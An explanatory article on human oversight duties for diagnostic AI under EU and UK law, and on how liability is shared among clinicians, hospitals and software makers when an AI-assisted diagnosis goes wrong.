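Under Article 14, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it isn't working properly, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse an output and to stop the system. Makers must also provide instructions explaining how accurate the system is, when it may fail and what oversight it needs.

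Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also generally keep the system's logs for at least six months when they are under its control. Support matters because a radiologist may have the authority to reject an output but no time to examine it. The Act doesn't specify how much time would be enough.

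The Act doesn't say whether the overseer should be a referring, reporting or treating clinician. Its wording also doesn't require anyone to approve each output, so software may be able to act alone if trained staff can monitor it and intervene. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With limited exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the logs must identify both reviewers. The Act has no equivalent rule for medical AI, so a hospital could comply without recording whether the radiologist agreed with the software.

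Device law also requires makers to reduce risks first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and training. A maker that could make its software miss fewer cancers therefore shouldn't rely instead on instructions telling radiologists to check carefully. But the regulation doesn't require a clinician to review every case, and DERM has a European certificate for use without such review. The notified body can check compliance with both laws in one assessment, and the maker can combine the paperwork.

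European data protection law may also limit how far a hospital can leave decisions to software. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, with tighter limits when they use health data. A clinician's token approval may not exempt a decision from this rule. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The ruling may not apply directly to medicine, but a hospital whose doctors almost always approve the AI's answer might have trouble showing that a person made the decision.

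### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The oversight duties for medical devices were due to apply from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to August 2, 2028. The duties apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the Act's own high-risk list, which includes those used for emergency patient triage.

Even then, systems already on the market generally won't have to meet the duties until their makers significantly change the design. Two hospitals could therefore use similar software under different rules for some years. A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 would stop the high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices. If legislators adopt it, the oversight rules for diagnostic AI may depend on later changes to device law.

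### Oversight of a prostate MRI pathway

Prostate MRI is an example of how these duties could apply when software handles some cases alone. Doctors use the scan to decide whether a man with suspected prostate cancer needs a biopsy. In a 2024 study, Saha and colleagues compared an AI system with the radiologists' original readings of 1,000 scans. At the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.1%, the AI's specificity was 68.9%, compared with their 69.0%. Results like these make letting software report the clearest cases attractive, but the study tested accuracy on past scans, not performance in a hospital pathway.

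Suppose a hospital buys software that issues its own reports on scans with very low risk scores and sends the rest, with suspicious areas marked, to a radiologist. The duties for the second group are fairly straightforward. The radiologist needs to see the marks, the score and the original images, and must be able to report a different finding. The maker's instructions should explain which scanners and patients the software suits and which cancers it tends to miss. The hospital has to choose a radiologist with the right training and give them time to disagree.

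No radiologist looks at the scans in the first group, so nobody can override an individual report before it goes out. Oversight has to apply to the group as a whole. Someone could check every week how many scans the software clears, read a random sample, and compare cleared scans with later biopsies. A sudden rise in the share of cleared scans might mean that the software misreads images from a new scanner. Whoever does these checks needs the authority to send every scan back to the radiologists immediately, and the hospital needs enough radiologists to read them.

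The urologist who sees the patient afterwards is another possible safeguard, because they know his PSA blood test result and family history and can order a biopsy despite a clear scan. But they need to know that software alone issued the report, or they might assume that a radiologist had looked at the images. The AI Act would allow the hospital to include both doctors in its oversight, but doesn't specify which one to choose.

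If the same hospital tried this with chest CT, it would face another obstacle, because European radiation safety law requires a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for each medical exposure to radiation, and that responsibility includes evaluating the result. MRI uses no ionising radiation, so this rule doesn't apply to it. Whether a person must look at a scan can therefore depend on the type of machine, even though a missed cancer may be just as dangerous.

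### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic AI in Great Britain under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate most of this technology. The regulations contain no general requirement for a clinician to review the output. As in the US, whether review is required depends largely on the maker's intended purpose, so some NHS hospitals can discharge patients after DERM classifies their moles as benign.

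Radiation law is stricter, and it applies to X-rays and CT scans whether or not a hospital uses AI. The employer must make sure that a person evaluates each exposure and records the result, so software can't be the only reader of a chest X-ray. That person needs proper training and the employer's authorisation, but doesn't have to be a radiologist. Reporting radiographers do much of this work, and a hospital can authorise an orthopaedic surgeon to evaluate X-rays in a fracture clinic.

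NHS England requires a different kind of clinical sign-off, in which a clinician approves the whole system but doesn't check individual patients' results. Its digital safety standards, DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, call for a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. The officer reviews the system's hazards and approves the safety case before staff start using the system. For a chest X-ray tool, the officer might ask what happens if the software labels the wrong lung or goes down overnight. This is probably the clearest UK example of a rule that specifies a clinician's role in health software.

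In its 2025 guidance, NHS England expects clinicians to check the output of software that listens to consultations and writes the notes before they rely on it. Guidance of this kind gives the checking to the clinician who was in the room, which makes sense because nobody else can tell whether the software left out something the patient said.

The MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. In its call for evidence, the commission asked how manufacturers, health care organisations and professionals should share responsibility for using AI safely. Because the recommendations are advisory, any new legal duty on a reviewing clinician would still need legislation or a rule from a body with the power to make one.

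## Who is liable when the AI or the reviewer is wrong

A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can usually seek compensation through a negligence claim, which concerns how a clinician, hospital or company behaved, or a product liability claim, which concerns whether the software was defective. A clinician's sign-off affects both because it identifies someone who accepted the AI's output and lets the software's maker argue that this person should have caught the mistake.

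### Negligence and defective products

To win a negligence claim, a patient has to prove duty, breach, causation and loss, according to Ungureanu, Matei and Malita (2025) in *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*. The patient must show that the clinician owed them reasonable care, fell below the accepted standard, and so caused an injury for which a court can award money.

The standard is ordinary competence, so a doctor can be wrong without being negligent. Under the British test from the 1957 Bolam case, doctors aren't negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors in their specialty accepts. That body can be very small. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Anderson, Torreggiani and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1995 judgment in favour of a surgeon although only 11 of 1,000 colleagues would have chosen the same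 operation. But since the Bolitho case in 1997, English judges have been able to reject an accepted practice that has no logical basis. A radiologist who approved an AI's answer without looking at the image could therefore be found negligent even if many colleagues did the same.

A claim can fail on causation even when the error is obvious. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a GP wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay cut his estimated chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected his claim because his chance was already below 50% before the delay. Many US states would allow some compensation for the lost chance. The same problem arises when software and a clinician both miss a cancer that was already advanced.

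In a product liability claim, the patient has to show that a defective product caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. One wrong answer doesn't prove a defect. With the settings the clinicians chose, the Greater Manchester chest X-ray software would miss about 4 in every 100 detectable cancers while working as described. A patient would have a stronger claim if the software performed much worse on one hospital's scanner and the maker had given no warning.

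US law gives makers another defence. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, the maker of a device that a doctor uses can generally meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. A required sign-off strengthens that defence, and autonomous use weakens it because there may be no doctor who can act on the warning.

### Following or rejecting the AI's advice

The table shows how exposed each party would probably be under ordinary negligence and product liability rules. "Right" means the AI's output matched the patient's actual condition. The details vary by country, and courts have settled few of them for AI.

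| What happened | Referring clinician | Reporting specialist | Treating clinician | Hospital | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | Low, if they act on the report | Low | Low for the diagnosis | Low | Low |
| Followed wrong advice | Higher if the history or examination contradicted it | High if a competent colleague would have seen the error | High if they gave risky treatment without confirming the disease | Higher if it tested the software poorly or left no time for review | High if the software was defective |
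| Rejected right advice | High if they ignored a warning they should have followed up | High, especially with no recorded reason | High if they ruled out the disease without a suitable test | Higher if it had no procedure for disagreements | Low, unless the warning was unclear |
| Rejected wrong advice | Low | Low | Low | Low, unless it ignores repeated errors | Low if nobody was harmed |
| Each assumed another had checked | Depends on what they had reason to believe | High if checking was their job | Depends on what they had reason to believe | High | Higher if the software was defective or its instructions were unclear |

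A hospital is also generally liable for its employees' negligence, so it may have to pay even when its own procedures were sound. Ungureanu and colleagues note an exception for on-call doctors who work independently of the hospital, although a patient who didn't know the doctor was independent may still be able to sue the hospital.

**The clinician follows correct advice.** Patients can still be harmed after a correct diagnosis. For example, a biopsy of a real lung nodule may puncture the lung, but a claim would concern how the doctor did the biopsy. The GP could be liable for losing a correct report or failing to tell the patient about it. Following the guideline for the next step helps everyone involved.

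**The clinician follows wrong advice.** If an AI misses a nodule on a chest X-ray and the radiologist agrees that the X-ray is clear, a court would ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. The radiologist might be excused if the nodule was very faint, but probably not just because the AI called the X-ray clear. A GP isn't expected to reread the X-ray, but could be liable for relying on the clear result if the patient was a heavy smoker coughing up blood and a guideline recommended urgent referral whatever the X-ray showed. A chest physician who started chemotherapy based on an area the AI had marked, without a biopsy, would be in a similar position.

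Following a guideline protects a clinician from liability more than following the AI does. If the AI's wrong advice matched a guideline that suited the patient, other competent doctors would probably have done the same. If the advice departed from the guideline, the clinician needs a medical reason for accepting it. The decision is harder to defend when guidelines disagree, as they do about blood pressure, because the software may apply a foreign threshold that few local doctors use.

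**The clinician rejects correct advice.** Without AI, a radiologist who misses a small cancer can argue that competent colleagues might have missed it too. That argument is weaker if the software had circled the cancer. Anderson and colleagues suggest that radiologists mention the flagged area in their report and explain why they disagree with the software. The radiologists could then defend the decision as an honest difference of opinion.

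Anderson and colleagues worry that commenting on every false alert would massively increase radiologists' workload. Judging by the LungIMPACT figures, it may not, at least for nodules. Expert reviewers judged 5,783 of the software's nodule marks to be false. At 20 seconds each, comments on all of them would take about 32 hours across 93,326 X-rays. Software that flags dozens of findings would add more work. A stock phrase pasted into every report would also be poor evidence that the radiologist had thought about the patient.

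A clinician is in the weakest legal position after rejecting AI advice that matched the guideline. A referring doctor who does this has to explain departing from both, though a single reason, such as the patient declining the scan, would explain both.

**The clinician rejects wrong advice.** If the endocrinologist reviewing the thyroid cyst overrides the AI and is right, the patient isn't injured and has no claim. The override still matters for later patients, because a hospital that has records of 50 similar false alarms, but neither tells the maker nor changes how it uses the software, will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the 51st. The same goes for a maker that received those records.

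### When each clinician thought another had checked

Suppose software classifies an X-ray as normal at two in the morning. The emergency doctor sends the patient home, expecting a radiologist to check the image the next day. The radiologist sees the AI result and the discharge, so they approve the result after a glance at the image. The GP receives a letter that says "chest X-ray normal" and stops worrying about the patient's cough. None of the three clinicians has examined the image carefully.

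The GP, the emergency doctor and the radiologist each owe the patient a separate duty, so a colleague's failure isn't a complete defence. Clinicians can still rely on colleagues when they have good reason to, and the GP probably did, because the letter looked like an ordinary report. The emergency doctor's liability depends on whether the X-ray needed to be read before the patient left. The radiologist is the most likely of the three to be liable, because the formal report was their job.

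The hospital could also be liable, because it designed a process in which everyone could assume that someone else was checking. Its own protocol matters more here than a clinical guideline. A protocol that assigns the check to a particular role makes it easier to establish who should have done it. Labelling the report "produced by software, not yet read by a clinician" would also have warned the GP.

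The patient may not know whom to sue. Ungureanu and colleagues list the people who might be involved in one mammogram, including the doctor who recommended it, the technician, the radiologist, and those who made, bought and installed the AI. They think suing everyone on that list would be excessive and expensive. In many legal systems, a patient can recover the full amount from any one party whose fault contributed to the injury, and that party can then seek a share from the others.

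### What mock jurors decide

In the US, a jury often decides whether a doctor was negligent, so researchers have tested how AI changes jurors' views. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers varied what the AI had found. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

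| What the AI found | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but more participants blamed them when the AI had been right. When the AI had been wrong too, participants blamed the radiologist about as often as when no AI was used, and the small differences could be due to chance. These results give a radiologist worried about being sued a reason to agree with the AI when in doubt, because rejecting correct advice adds to the risk and accepting wrong advice doesn't seem to. This could make automation bias worse.

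Penn State's *How AI Integrated Clinical Workflow Lowers Medical Liability Perception* reports that participants were less likely to blame the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rates. This makes sense, because a flag from software that is usually wrong is much weaker evidence that the radiologist was careless than a flag from software that is nearly always right.

In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether it matters to jurors that a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result. They gave 282 mock jurors another case of a missed brain bleed. The AI had correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. 74.7% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist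 had read the scan once, with the AI's result visible, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

The second figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. Reading twice seems to have removed most of the extra blame for disagreeing with a correct AI. The imaginary patient was equally badly injured in both versions, so the result shows how far reading twice protects the radiologist, not the patient. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce blame when the AI also misses the abnormality.

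*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which Americans and Germans judged a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

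| The doctor's decision | 1,202 US laypeople | 1,358 German laypeople | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted non-standard advice | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected non-standard advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious misprint on this scale.)

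The researchers included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts. All three groups rated the doctor lowest for rejecting standard advice. They rated accepting and rejecting non-standard advice about equally. These results don't support the concern of Price and other legal scholars that the law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice.

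These experiments are useful, but they do not closely resemble a trial, because participants judged short descriptions alone, without cross-examination or discussion with other jurors. The German study concerned a drug dose rather than a diagnosis, drew its physicians from four academic hospitals, and excluded about 44% of the laypeople who took part. Its ratings also differed by less than one point on a seven-point scale.

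### Actual disputes

Published decisions on AI-assisted diagnosis are hard to find. Ungureanu and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2024 and describe a lack of precedents in imaging. Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed more than 800 US injury cases involving AI or conventional software and found that few of the courts' opinions concerned AI. Published decisions don't show how often patients complain, because many malpractice claims settle without a published judgment, and a patient may never learn that software was involved.

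The most detailed study of actual disputes comes from China. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition*, examined 17 disputes over AI-assisted diagnosis of children, using court judgments, mediation files and a hospital's legal records. They attributed 41.2% of the cases mainly to faults in the algorithm and another 41.2% to negligence by the hospital. In 64.7%, they thought the parties held liable didn't match those who had caused the harm.

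That last figure, 64.7%, represents only 11 of 17 disputes, all connected with one hospital, and the mismatch depends on the researchers' own judgement of who caused what. Yang and Yang call the study exploratory and warn against generalising from it. If the figure were typical, it would be a serious criticism of how courts and mediators handle these cases.

### The EU's new product liability rules

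European patients will soon have a clearer route to compensation from software companies. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December", which a correction in May 2026 changed to "after 8 December".)

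Consider again the smoker whose chest X-ray the software and the radiologist both called normal, five months before a biopsy showed cancer. Under the directive, a claim against the maker would go roughly as follows:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and complaints about similar nodules, with protection for trade secrets.
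2. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective. It does the same if the patient shows that the software broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused it.
3. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the patient shows that what is presumed is likely.
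5. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that no reader could have seen the nodule.

The court would judge whether the software provided the safety that a person is entitled to expect, taking into account its instructions, its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. While the software is under their control, makers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates or by a lack of updates needed for safety. A maker could therefore be liable for leaving an outdated and dangerous guideline in its software. However, software isn't defective merely because a better version exists.

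Under the directive, the maker's liability to the patient also isn't reduced when a defect and a third party's mistake both caused the harm. The patient in this example could therefore recover the full amount from the maker even if the radiologist was careless, and the maker can't avoid this through its contract with the hospital. The maker may still be able to recover part of the money from the hospital or the radiologist under national law.

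A hospital can count as a manufacturer. The directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, which could cover a hospital that builds its own risk score. It also includes anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. The definition of putting a product into service requires commercial activity, so a public hospital might argue that it doesn't meet this condition.

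According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, software already on sale stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring it under the new ones. Many diagnostic products change often enough for this to matter within a few years.

### How far countries have got

EU countries must write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In September, three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known public progress, according to the lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, a statement by the Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports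 that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December.

If a country is late in writing a directive into its national law, patients there may have to rely on the old law in the meantime, because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

Countries generally can't make the directive's rules stricter or more lenient, but Lanphear and colleagues found some differences between national drafts. Most drafts let makers escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but Finland excludes this defence. Finland and Sweden have also dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which might help patients but could conflict with the directive.

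The UK is considering a similar change. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The Commission expects to report in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove negligence involving AI. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. National law therefore still governs negligence claims against doctors and hospitals, without the new directive's presumptions. A patient may find it easier to prove a case against the maker than against the hospital that chose the software and decided how to use it.

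### Do clinicians absorb the blame?

Clinicians may be held liable for errors they had little chance of preventing. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that buys software said to outperform doctors. The clinic has its physicians check the software's answers instead of assessing patients fully, then gives them more patients because checking is quicker. The physicians start approving every answer. When a patient is harmed, the physician who signed off looks responsible, although the clinic set the workload and another company built the software.

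Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" from Elish and Hwang for a person who takes the blame in this way. They argue that an X-ray machine only supplies information, while diagnostic software combines the patient's data with medical knowledge and recommends an answer. If the decision is partly the software's, they see no good reason for the doctor to bear all the liability.

In interviews reported in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed AI recommendation. One psychiatrist thought that a doctor who trusted a machine's assessment would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. Other physicians worried about their legal risk when their assessment differed from the AI's.

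The reply is that naming one decision-maker protects patients. A patient with a wrong diagnosis can question a doctor, but may never find out which company supplied the software or which version was running. A doctor who is accountable for the decision has a reason to look carefully and to admit doubt. Giorgetti and colleagues accept much of this, and want human oversight partly because doctors can consider patients' values, which software often overlooks. If every error were treated as a shared failure of the system, each party could blame the others and the patient might get no compensation.

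These positions are easier to reconcile if we separate who answers to the patient from who pays damages. A named doctor can explain the diagnosis, correct it and tell the patient about an error, without paying for one that a reasonable check wouldn't have found. Negligence law already allows this in principle, because it requires only reasonable care in the circumstances. In practice, a doctor who had 12 seconds per image needs evidence that the hospital imposed that pace, and may have to go through a stressful lawsuit to present it.

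The reply is also much weaker for tasks the named doctor can't do. A GP can't tell whether software has misread the back of a patient's eye, so making the GP liable for the reading wouldn't make it safer. The GP can make sure that the right patient was tested and that a positive result led to a referral, so it is reasonable to hold them liable for those steps.

### Who should pay

For autonomous software, the simplest remedy is to hold the developer liable and require it to carry insurance. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* reports that Abràmoff and colleagues would hold developers responsible when a clinician has used the system properly, but clinicians responsible when they use AI only as an aid. That division is sensible when the AI is clearly autonomous or clearly an aid, but less helpful for an AI-drafted report, where the radiologist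 is formally in charge but the AI may have written most of the words.

Insurance would give makers a reason to reduce errors if the price depended on their record. In the earlier example of diabetic eye screening, the software missed 13 cases among 1,000 people tested. Suppose that one in 100 missed cases led to a successful claim averaging $200,000. The expected cost per test would be:

13 × 1% × $200,000 ÷ 1,000 = $26

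If only one in 1,000 missed cases led to a claim, the cost would fall to $2.60. The claim rates and the payment are invented, but the calculation shows why early insurance could be expensive. Insurers have little claims history, and a single software fault could injure many patients at once.

In a contractual indemnity, one party promises to cover another's losses. A hospital could refuse to buy software unless the maker agreed to pay for claims caused by its errors, including claims against clinicians. The maker may cap what it will pay, or pay only if a clinician reviewed every output as the instructions required, which would exclude the rushed reviews that cause much of the concern. A large hospital group can negotiate better terms than a small practice. An indemnity is worth little if the maker goes bankrupt, so the hospital should ask for proof of insurance.

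No-fault schemes compensate patients without requiring proof of negligence. New Zealand covers injuries from treatment, including some diagnostic failures, and in return bars most lawsuits for compensation. Sweden's patient insurance pays for avoidable injuries, including some caused by a wrong diagnosis. Such schemes suit cases in which several clinicians and a piece of software each contributed to the error, because the patient doesn't have to work out the role each played. The scheme's administrators still have to decide whether the missed diagnosis caused the harm, which may be the hardest part of the case.

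The EU directive allows countries to compensate patients through funds when no liable party can pay, preferably without public money. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that Germany's consumer federation suggested at a hearing creating a fund like the one that protects package travellers, if future incidents showed a need. A fund for diagnostic AI could charge makers a small fee for each use. But a flat fee would make careful makers subsidise careless ones, so the fee should rise with a product's record of serious errors.
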